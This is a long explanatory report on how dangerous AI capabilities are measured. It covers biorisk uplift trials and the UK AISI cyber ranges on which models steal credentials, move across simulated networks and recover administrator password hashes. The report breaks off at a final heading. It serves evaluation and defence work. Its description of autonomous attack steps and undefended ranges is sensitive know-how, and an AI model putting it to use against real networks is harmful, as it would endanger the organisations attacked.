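# Long, realistic tasks as evidence that an AI system has a dangerous capability

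## Ruling a dangerous capability out and ruling it in

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help people cause severe harm. Most of these evaluations concern cyber attacks or biology. They test, for example, whether a model can break into a company's network or guide someone with little training through producing a pathogen. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, as do private testing firms and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

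The tests take two main forms. An item-level test, such as a multiple-choice virology exam, consists of short questions or puzzles that are each scored separately. An end-to-end task runs from a starting position to a final goal, so every necessary step must succeed. For example, a model might start with access to one machine on a simulated network and have to reach a particular server. Early evaluations were mostly item-level, but evaluators increasingly use end-to-end tasks because the leading models now answer nearly all of the short questions correctly.

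The results matter because developers have promised to act on them. A capability threshold is a level of ability, written down in advance, at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a policy with such thresholds in September 2023. In a post on the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) describes the logic as if-then, meaning that if a model exceeds a certain level, the company must introduce stricter protections. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025.

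Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines one of the company's thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy such weapons. Evaluators cannot test this directly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that they cannot let an amateur try to build a bioweapon with AI, but they can check whether the model helps that amateur pass a multiple-choice test on the subject.

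Item-level tests were also practical. A computer can mark them, and they are the only evaluations whose scores outsiders can easily compare across companies and over time, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Arden Berg. While models were weak, a short test was enough, because a model that does badly on a biology quiz is unlikely to be much help with a weapon. Lawrence Chan of the evaluation group METR told Transformer, for *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, that developers were implicitly relying on low scores to justify their releases.

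A low score of this sort is rule-out evidence, meaning evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, while rule-in evidence is evidence that it has one. Anthropic used the same terms in its system card for Claude Opus 4, published with the model in May 2025, and classed most of its evaluations as rule-out. It said that rule-in evaluations set a higher bar and require consistent success, and usually also an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do at a task with AI than with the resources they already had.

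The low scores did not last. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a web search, came out in 2023, and models matched human performance on it within a year. LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory biology, came out in July 2024. By September, Transformer reported, an OpenAI model scored 75% on the benchmark's questions about correcting faulty laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts with internet access. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a survey of 60 widely used tests of language models, which found that nearly half showed signs of saturation, meaning that leading models score so high that the test no longer separates them.

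### What a pass and a failure are worth

High scores on a saturated test are only slightly alarming, even though low scores were reassuring. In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, Righetti (2024) complained of a "weird one-directionality" in the tests of the time. A model that failed was probably safe, but a model that passed might or might not be dangerous. A model that passed a knowledge test might still be unable to troubleshoot a real experiment. Even if it passed a troubleshooting test, a beginner might not know what to ask it or be able to carry out its advice.

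Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows where the asymmetry comes from. In its odds form it reads

$$\frac{P(\text{capable} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{incapable} \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{capable})}{P(\text{incapable})} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{capable})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{incapable})}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how often capable and incapable models produce the result. A ratio near 1 means the result is weak evidence either way.

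Suppose an evaluator starts out 20% confident that a model has a dangerous capability, which is odds of 0.25. The pass rates below are invented for illustration.

| Test | Capable models that pass | Incapable models that pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy item-level test | 99% | 80% | about 24% | about 1% |
| Hard end-to-end task | 60% | 3% | about 83% | about 9% |

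A pass on the easy test multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.80, or 1.24, which raises them to 0.31, a belief of 24%. A failure multiplies them by 0.01/0.20, or 0.05, and belief drops to about 1%. On the hard task, a pass multiplies the odds by 0.60/0.03, or 20, and belief rises to 83%. A failure multiplies them by only 0.40/0.97, or about 0.41, because many capable models fail too. Belief falls to 9%, which is still too high to rule the capability out.

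So a pass rate is of little use on its own, because the value of a test depends on the gap between the two pass rates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same point about red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. If a procedure succeeds 90% of the time against risky models and 10% of the time against acceptable ones, a single failed attempt is stronger evidence that a model is acceptable than five failed attempts with a procedure whose rates are 90% and 85%. If both rates are 90%, a failed attempt is no evidence either way.

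Nearly all the value of the easy test comes from failures, and once a test saturates, new models stop failing it. A pass raises belief that the model has the capability by only four percentage points. Ten passes would raise it to about 68% if the tests were independent, but quizzes that draw on the same published biology are far from independent. A model that passes one will probably pass the others, so each additional pass adds less evidence.

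Failing the hard task also leaves it uncertain whether the model has the capability. If a model passes the easy test and fails the hard one, and the two results are independent given its true ability, the evaluator's probability that it can help make a weapon falls from 20% to about 11%. Most people would not want to release a model with that much risk, but they would not call the result proof of danger.

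This reasoning assumes that a failure reflects the model's ability, but failures often reflect a lack of elicitation, the effort evaluators put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, time and computing budget. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cyber security. On a test of exploiting one class of software flaw, GPT-4 Turbo first succeeded 5% of the time. With better tools, the same model reached 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted on its policy's update page that some of its own evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several answers, though it judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low.

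Weak elicitation makes failure on an easy test less informative, and that failure was what made easy tests useful. If clumsy prompting meant that only 70% of capable models passed the easy test, along with 50% of incapable ones, a failure would lower belief that the model is capable from 20% to about 13%, rather than to 1% as with the original figures. Barnett and Thiergart argue more broadly that evaluations can only set a lower bound on ability, since no one can show that a better method would not have worked. That is true in principle, but for misuse they accept a weaker standard, that evaluators need to outdo the attackers they are worried about. Evaluators have some advantages over attackers, such as access to versions of a model that do not refuse dangerous requests. The standard looks achievable against an amateur, but evaluators may well fall short against a well-funded state.

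### The Claude Opus 4 decision

This reasoning became harder to sustain when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than any it had used before. They included tighter security against theft of the model and classifiers, which are separate models that monitor a conversation and block a narrow range of weapons-related content. Anthropic did not claim that the model had crossed the CBRN threshold, but it had not ruled this out. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that under the company's policy, the safeguards apply if a model reaches a threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it.

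The evidence in Anthropic's system card was mixed, even in the tests that came closest to whole tasks. In one trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. The result was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule the capability out, which seems fair given a margin of 13 points either way on both averages. Every participant also made at least one critical error.

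The system card also reports two long virology tasks, in which the model worked by itself on designs and laboratory protocols. Anthropic would treat the capability as ruled out if the model scored below 50%, and as ruled in if it scored above 80%. Claude Opus 4's best score in five runs (attempts at the task) was 83% on one task, just above the rule-in threshold, and 72% on the other, between the two thresholds. Anthropic wrote only that the scores raised its level of concern.

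For Epoch AI, Ho and Berg examined whether tests like these measure the risk at all. Across eight AI companies, they found that automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Most of the public sets had saturated. The best, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers practical laboratory problems so specialised that expert virologists average 22% on questions in their own areas, and models had overtaken the experts. Ho and Berg still considered a high score "highly ambiguous". None of the tests measured hands-on skill, and they accounted for laboratory access marginally at most, although sceptics of AI-assisted bioweapons consider these the decisive obstacles.

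The non-public evaluations were hard to judge from outside because little detail was available. Epoch AI noticed that an uplift of 5 times in the uplift trial would require a score of 125%, because the control group scored 25%. Anthropic gave a second criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means the difference between the two groups' scores, it was also out of reach, since the most anyone could gain over 25% is 75 points. Unless the scoring scale went above 100%, which the system card does not specify, the trial could only have ruled the capability out.

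Ho and Berg nevertheless concluded that Anthropic was largely justified. The evaluations gave no strong evidence that a model could enable an amateur to make a weapon, but they didn't rule it out either, and the policy depended only on whether the company could rule out the risk. The same evidence would be a poor basis for a measure that required proof of danger, such as halting a release or asking competitors to do what Anthropic had done.

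### The zone of ambiguity

By February 2026 Anthropic saw this as a general problem, and in its post on the revised policy it described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had arrived by the time the trial finished. Anthropic had hoped that other companies and governments would act once a model crossed a threshold, and it conceded that its own uncertainty weakened the case for doing so.

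The new policy loosened the link between tests and thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company cannot say in much detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a line. Two months later, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model saturated many of its most objectively scored evaluations. That left it with trends in performance, which it called highly noisy, and with its own staff's impressions of the model, which it called inherently subjective. (It has since judged a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to have the capability for known weapons.)

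The same thing happened in cyber security. In July 2026, David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, told Axios that his company's AI agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with some extra training and human expertise (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*). By the end of 2025, the firm had decided those benchmarks were useless.

### The case for whole tasks, and the doubts

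The obvious response is to test the whole job. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends evaluations that require a model to carry out a realistic task, scored finely enough to show how close the model is to a threshold. Slater wants tests to cover longer, more sophisticated attacks and to record the money and effort each one takes. Studying how models solve the easy questions would take less work. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* finds that records of correct answers still hold information about ability. But the method uses those records to predict performance on harder tasks, so someone still has to build those tasks.

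Righetti proposed working backwards from a "gold standard" experiment. A large group of non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with AI mentors and half with only the internet. Each would have $50,000, perhaps three months, and access to something like a garage laboratory. Success would be rule-in evidence that could justify very burdensome measures. Righetti acknowledges that even this design leaves open who counts as a non-expert and whether a 5% success rate would be frightening enough to act on. A reader of the essay added that if both groups did well, that would be bad news about biology but little reason to restrict the AI.

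The first obstacles are money and time. Righetti's trial would have cost far more than anything companies had announced at the time, and Anthropic's experience with its laboratory study suggests that when a slow test is finished, newer models may already have overtaken the one tested. End-to-end tasks also yield few data points. A question set gives hundreds of separate scores, while a simulated attack that takes many hours gives one outcome. Sampling error is therefore large, and repeating the same task does not make up for having few tasks.

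Test tasks may also differ from the real activities they are meant to represent. Slater told Axios that current tests cover only the basics, and that evaluators remain "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do damage in a real environment. A simulated network may lack defenders, and writing a plan for an experiment involves no lab work. In the worked example, a pass on the hard task was strong evidence almost entirely because of the assumption that only 3% of incapable models could pass. Every simplification that makes a task easier than the real thing raises that figure. If it were 15%, the same pass would leave the evaluator 50% confident that the model has the capability, rather than 83%.

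## Simulated company networks with a planted way in

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an attacker, human or AI, pursues a goal over many steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began with two. The Last Ones imitates a company's office network, and Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system, which runs machinery in a plant. Each has a planted path, a route to the goal that the designers deliberately left open. No model had finished either range in February 2026, but one had finished both by May.

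### Why AISI moved on from puzzles

AISI's earlier cyber tests were mostly capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model connects to a server with a security flaw and must find a string of text, the flag, on it. A program can mark the answer by comparing strings. This suited AISI because it often has only a short time with a new model before its release.

Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the institute's plans, that the puzzles are poor imitations of a company network. Most involve only Linux servers. They have a handful of small environments that can all reach one another, so a quick scan gives the attacker the whole layout. They have few false leads and almost never any monitoring, and the attacker only has to find some text, whereas a real one might need to get data out or make equipment do something. Much of a real intrusion is also "incredibly boring",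 so people who solve puzzles for fun rarely see that part, though Ghanem thought it was probably among the most useful things to measure.

Puzzles also test skills one at a time. The security lab Irregular introduces its own scenario-based test in *CyScenarioBench* and notes that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or recover from their own mistakes. And the easier puzzles no longer separated the leading models. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, every current frontier model had fully solved AISI's basic tasks since at least February 2026.

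### How the ranges work

AISI looked for existing ranges first. Ghanem said that most were made for training people, and tended to demonstrate a particular flaw and leave the attacker few choices. Software that assembles ranges from stock parts is poor at producing a coherent network in which, for example, a document on one machine reveals the layout of another section. Few people have the skills to build such a network by hand, and most of them are busy defending real ones.

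AISI solved this by running many virtual machines (complete simulated computers) on its own servers. Designers can then mix operating systems and put firewalls between sections of the network. The security firm SpecterOps, on its page *Cyber Ranges for AI*, quotes AISI thanking the firm for its expertise in designing and building the ranges.

The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of the network) and an attack route of 32 steps, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The model starts inside the network without login details. Ghanem explained that AISI assumed this initial access because attackers have many ways to get it and AISI was more interested in what they could do next. The model has to explore the network, find weaknesses, steal credentials and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected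 database. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 describes the weaknesses in AISI's ranges as common ones, such as unpatched software, faulty settings and reused passwords. Cooling Tower has only seven steps, but the model has to get through ordinary IT systems as well as the industrial ones.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the model repeatedly chooses a command and reads the result, using the tools of Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing. Each run has a budget of up to 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), counting both what the model reads and what it writes. A full run costs about $85 at the list prices of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. No model can hold that much text at once, so when the record of the run gets too long, the model writes a summary that replaces the older parts. The model is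 told whether it has reached the final goal, but gets no signal about partial progress.

The score is the number of steps completed, usually averaged over several runs. AISI also groups the 32 steps into nine milestones, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover of the network. This way of scoring depends on the planted path, since designers can only list the steps of a route they already know. It also means that the model is searching for something that certainly exists, an assurance that an attacker on a real network doesn't have. (AISI's later range, Zero Energy, has no planted path, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports.)

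Neither range had defenders or defensive software, and a model was not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. In 2025 Ghanem had said that the first thing to check was probably whether models can avoid detection, and described plans for realistic monitoring. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the research organisation RAND, likewise argues that cyber evaluations should include active defenders.

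The missing defences matter more when the token budget is large. A hundred million tokens allows a lot of trial and error, and on a monitored network every failed attempt is another chance for someone to notice. So a model that finishes a range through persistence might not get far against a company with a competent security team. AISI rightly treats a pass as evidence only that a model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them.

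### More tokens, more steps

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's first large study of the two ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Newer models got further with the same number of tokens. With 10 million tokens, the oldest model, GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 9.8.

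Larger budgets helped too, and they did so in a regular way. Progress was log-linear, meaning that each multiplication of the budget added about the same number of steps:

$$\text{average steps} \approx a + b \log_{10}(\text{tokens})$$

Here $b$ is the number of steps that a tenfold increase in budget adds. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps at the higher budget, so its $b$ was about 6, or a little under two steps for each doubling. Eighteen months of new models had added about eight steps at 10 million tokens, so giving Opus 4.6 ten times as many tokens added roughly three-quarters as many steps as that progress had. Increasing the budget also required no particular technical skill, as AISI pointed out, so an attacker with money can do it as easily as an evaluator can.

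The returns from extra tokens diminish quickly, though. If Opus 4.6's trend continued, it would need around 40 billion tokens per run to complete all 32 steps on average. The trend may not hold, and the later steps may be harder. Still, the estimate suggests that a better model is a more plausible way to complete the range than a bigger token budget alone.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a similar pattern that AISI and Irregular had found on shorter cyber tasks. Until late 2025, extra budget rarely changed results much, because models lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from failures. Newer models make better use of it, so comparing models at a fixed low budget holds back the best ones most. AISI reports in *More compute, more capability* that no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. A test that stopped at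 10 million would have recorded no completions, even for the models that finished the range with larger budgets.

When the aim is to rule out a capability, the shape of the curve matters as much as the score. If a model is still gaining steps when the budget runs out, its score is only a lower bound. If the curve has gone flat, a low score is better evidence that the model can't do the task, at least with those tools and that way of running it. AISI saw no plateau in its study of seven models. McFadyen and colleagues later applied a stricter test to five models, checking whether they still improved between 50 million and 100 million tokens. Three did, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability, and Claude Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high score with few steps left to gain.

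The best single run in the study of seven models completed 22 of the 32 steps. AISI estimated that these steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. The run therefore covered 69% of the steps but only about 43% of the expert's time. The remaining ten steps would take an expert about 48 minutes each on average, compared with about 16 for the completed ones, so a step count can make a model look closer to finishing than it is.

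By April 2026, AISI was estimating about 20 hours for the same 32 steps, up from the earlier estimate of 14. Its announcement didn't explain the change, and it has used the new figure since. Restating the best run as 6 hours out of 20 would be wrong, because some of the extra time may belong to steps the model had completed.

On Cooling Tower, the most recent models in the study completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and none got past the third.

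### The first complete attacks

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that it did so in 3 of 10 runs and completed an average of 22 steps across all ten. It did not finish Cooling Tower, the industrial range. These results went out of date even though the model's name stayed the same, because AISI then received a later checkpoint, a version from further on in the model's development. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, the first completions of that range.

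Reports on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 give three different completion rates for The Last Ones. OpenAI's system card, published on 23 April, says the model finished 1 of 10 runs. AISI's own report a week later gave 2 of 10, according to Digital Today, and AISI's May update gave 3 of 10.

These probably aren't misprints. GPT-5.5's average on AISI's hardest puzzles also rose between the first two reports, from 66.7% to 71.4%, while the older GPT-5.4 stayed at 52.4%. That suggests new runs or a different version of GPT-5.5 more than a change in the test. AISI had access to at least two versions before release, one of them with reduced refusals. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* labels the model "GPT-5.5-Cyber" in its description of AISI's May chart. The cause remains uncertain, but 3 of 10 is AISI's latest figure and the best one to use. In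 all the accounts, GPT-5.5 could finish The Last Ones at least occasionally and had not finished Cooling Tower.

A model that anyone would be able to download soon had the same ability. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the best recent models. But it finished The Last Ones once in ten runs and completed an average of 17 steps, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

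| Model | Average steps, The Last Ones | Full completions, The Last Ones | Full completions, Cooling Tower | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | None | AISI, April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 22 | 3 of 10 | None | AISI, April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | – | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | AISI, May 2026 |
| GPT-5.5, latest figure | – | 3 of 10 | None | AISI, May 2026 |
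| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | – | The Decoder, July 2026 |

### Average steps and full completion

Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3 got almost equally far on average, but only Kimi K3 ever completed the attack. The average doesn't capture this difference, because ten runs that all stop at step 16 can have the same average as a mix of early failures and a few complete attacks.

The first Mythos Preview result was a mixture of that kind. Its ten runs averaged 22 steps, for a total of 220. The three complete runs account for 96 of those, so the seven incomplete runs averaged just under 18. That is only slightly further than Opus 4.6 got on average, so most of Mythos Preview's six-step lead came from the three runs it completed.

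Finishing is hard because the chances multiply. If $p_k$ is the probability that a model completes step $k$ after completing all the earlier ones, then

$$P(\text{finish}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_{32}$$

If every step were equally difficult, a model that finished 3 runs in 10 would be succeeding at about 96.3% of the steps it attempted, and one that finished 6 in 10 would be succeeding at about 98.4%. The improvement between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints could therefore reflect a small gain in reliability at each step, although in practice a few difficult steps probably matter more than the rest.

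Full completion is the better evidence that a model can carry out a whole attack without help. But a partial attack can still do damage, and someone else may be able to continue it. RAND observed one AI model using another model's progress against a target, which saved it time and money. If the worry is a skilled person working with a model, the average number of steps completed is informative even when the model never finishes.

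OpenAI scores its own ranges in a third way. It runs each scenario 16 times and records a pass if any run succeeds. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 scenarios on this measure. The method is good at detecting whether a model can complete a scenario at all, which is relevant when an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, but it is a poor measure of reliability. A model with a 10% chance of success on each run would pass about 81% of the time, since $1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 0.81$, and each pass would count the same as one from a model that succeeded on every run.

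Counting steps or completions provides little evidence about the parts of a range that a model never reached. The clearest example is Mythos Preview's first attempt at Cooling Tower, where the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections before reaching the industrial ones. AISI warned that this failure didn't necessarily show weakness in industrial environments. In the formula, one of the early probabilities was low and the later ones were unknown. The later checkpoint's three completions don't prove that the first could have handled the industrial steps, but they show that it would have been risky to treat the April failure as reassurance about power stations or factories.

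Even the reason for a stall can be unclear. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones until step 11 and then stopped making progress. AISI said the record of steps alone couldn't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. Starting some runs from a later point in the attack would help distinguish between the two.

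The Decoder reported that by July four closed models had finished The Last Ones, and that the leading American models averaged 28.5 of its 32 steps. AISI had warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the most capable models.

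## Simulated networks that are hardened or defended

The Last Ones had no defenders and was built with a path through it. Newer ranges change one or both of these conditions. AISI's Zero Energy, whose results came out on 1 December 2026, is hardened, meaning it has strong security controls, and has no planted path. Two other research teams have built ranges where defensive software or an AI defender works against the attacker. OpenAI's newest models solved Zero Energy in every run they completed, but no security team was trying to stop them. Results against active defences are more mixed and come from older models.

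### How AISI built Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with SpecterOps, which had worked on its earlier ranges. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the network as "threat-modelled" and "security design reviewed". The designers first worked out how someone might attack it, and experts from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on cyber defence, then checked the design. The experts found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which takes this detail from another outlet's summary.

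Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* reports that the network has three Active Directory forests, one each for corporate, management and research systems. Active Directory is Microsoft's software for managing accounts and permissions. A forest is a group of accounts with its own administrators, so control of one forest doesn't automatically give control of another. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and endpoint protection software looks for malicious activity on individual computers.

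The models started on a Kali Linux machine with a network connection but no login details. They had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. As proof, a model had to submit the correct password hash for the main administrator account there, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows an attacker can often use it in place of the password. AISI told the models the goal but gave them no hints. It ran the tests offline and separately monitored the models to keep them within the limits of the test.

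Marking is easy because a hash is either right or wrong. But nobody knew of a route through Zero Energy, so AISI couldn't count steps as it had on The Last Ones, and a failure doesn't show how close a model came. A success is stronger evidence of capability, because a model can't have memorised a solution that nobody had found.

### What the models did

AISI tested three OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July, failed every time.

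AISI carried out the GPT-6.2 Astra runs between 10 and 13 November, using a version from before the model's release, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The median was 15.4 hours, a little over a third of GPT-6 Astra's 42.6. The median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million that AISI had allowed for a run on The Last Ones, a much easier range.

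AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. CursDeGuvernare reported that the institute had been revising its forecasts upwards all year and that progress had still outpaced them.

AISI also reported that the Astra models behaved on Zero Energy in a way it hadn't seen on its earlier ranges. Those ranges mostly required an attacker to find common weaknesses and exploit them in a sensible order. On Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses about how the hardened services behaved, designed experiments to test them, and combined what they learned on different systems. When they lacked a suitable tool, they built one or repaired a broken one. AISI took this as a sign of stronger autonomous problem-solving.

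Part of the novelty may come from the range. A model that can log in with a reused password has no reason to design an experiment, so older models could have had some of this ability without showing it. But GPT-5.6 Sol also attempted Zero Energy and did far worse, which suggests that the newer models are better at this kind of work. Removing the well-known weaknesses from a network did not keep these models out of its most protected systems, which is worrying for defenders.

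### Which way the limits bias the result

The most awkward limit is an error in the range's router. AISI had intended the models to break into the company's externally reachable machines before they could attack anything behind them. The error let the models reach protected internal services directly from the starting machine, including the servers that control logins. Diario TI reported that AISI's own review had missed it. AISI says the models therefore began in a position of "assumed compromise", like an attacker who has already got inside, although they still had no login details.

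This makes the result look stronger than it is, because the models could skip a stage of the attack. It also makes it less certain that the network had no known way through. The NCSC had reviewed a design in which the outer machines stood between the attacker and the internal services, but the models attacked a network where they could bypass those machines. The results don't show whether a complete route exists from outside.

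The error didn't make the range easy, however. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same unintended access and still failed every attempt. The attacker also starts inside the network in The Last Ones, so the error has little effect on a comparison of the two ranges, but it weakens any claim that the models could have broken into the company from the internet.

AISI also tested all three models with their cyber safeguards switched off. This overstates what someone could do with the public versions, which refuse or block some requests, but not the models' underlying ability, which is what a capability test is supposed to measure. With the safeguards on, a failure might only have meant that the model refused. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards were also off, so refusals are an unlikely explanation for its failures.

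The endpoint protection ran automatically, but no human or AI investigated alerts or responded to the intrusion. This probably inflated the success rate considerably, because a median run of 15.4 hours would give a security team a lot of time to isolate a machine or lock an account. The test didn't measure whether the models could avoid detection, so it is unknown how much a team would have reduced the success rate.

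The range also lacked some protections that a hardened Windows network might have. AISI turned off virtualization-based security, a group of features that includes Credential Guard, which shields login secrets held on a machine. These features did not work well on the range because its computers were themselves virtual machines. The systems' latest software updates were from before September 2026, so they were more than two months out of date when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. The missing features and old updates probably both made the attack easier. The old updates matter less for judging whether models could attack ordinary companies, many of which are slow to patch.

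The network's size and tidiness could bias the result in either direction. Zero Energy is smaller than most companies' networks, so a model has less to search, but it also lacks real users and the old, half-forgotten systems that accumulate in real companies, which often give attackers an easier way in. Everything runs on the company's own premises, which AISI acknowledged is unusual today. Most organisations now rely on cloud services to manage logins and security. Attacking cloud systems would take partly different skills, so success on Zero Energy is only indirect evidence that a model could do it.

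The goal was also narrow. Recovering one administrator's password hash gives an attacker a great deal of power, but the models didn't then have to find valuable data, get it out of the network or disrupt the company's work, as a real attacker might need to. The test overstates success if these later steps are difficult, though an attacker with administrative control has already done much of the difficult work.

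### AISI's minimum and the NCSC's reading

AISI regards the result as a minimum, writing that the new behaviour "leads us to believe that their capabilities likely exceed what we have shared" (quoted by Engadget). Better tools around the model, a larger budget or a human directing the work could all improve performance, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The perfect scores also suggest a minimum, because when a model succeeds in every run, the test can't show how much harder a network it could have managed.

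That argument is sound for the task AISI set, but a real attack has other stages. A simple way to see this is to split the chance of success into three parts:

$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) = a \times b \times c$$

Here $a$ is the chance of getting into the network from outside, $b$ is the chance of reaching the goal from there if nobody interferes, and $c$ is the chance that defenders then fail to stop the attack in time. Zero Energy suggests that $b$ is high for the Astra models on this kind of network, but it provides almost no evidence about $a$ or $c$. For illustration, if $a$ were 30% and $c$ were 50%, an attack would succeed only 15% of the time even if $b$ were 100%. So the result can be a minimum for what the models can do inside an unwatched network and still be far above their success rate against a whole company.

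AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents the result as evidence of a rapid advance since April, and AISI thinks it supports OpenAI's own "Critical" cyber rating for both models. But AISI also says that a real attacker would have to get initial access, "avoid or outpace" detection, and deal with the safeguards on public models. In the next version of Zero Energy, AISI plans to isolate parts of the network from each other more strongly and to test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Results from both would give separate evidence about $a$ and $b$.

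On the same day, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), in which its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, called on organisations to respond. He cautioned that the test didn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. Yet he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

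These statements are compatible because an attacker who doesn't care which company to rob can try many. In the invented example, a 15% chance is poor odds against one company, but an attacker who tried 100 similar ones would expect to get into about 15. Real networks with weaker controls than Zero Energy's might be even easier to break into. AISI's test alone wouldn't justify the NCSC's estimate, which also depends on the NCSC's knowledge of ordinary British networks.

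According to Diario TI, Haigh thought such attacks would be detectable, but that detection would help only if defenders reacted in time. Haigh expected models that anyone can download to reach similar ability during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that such models are four to six months behind the leading ones. The NCSC advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

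### AgentCyberRange and the traces models leave

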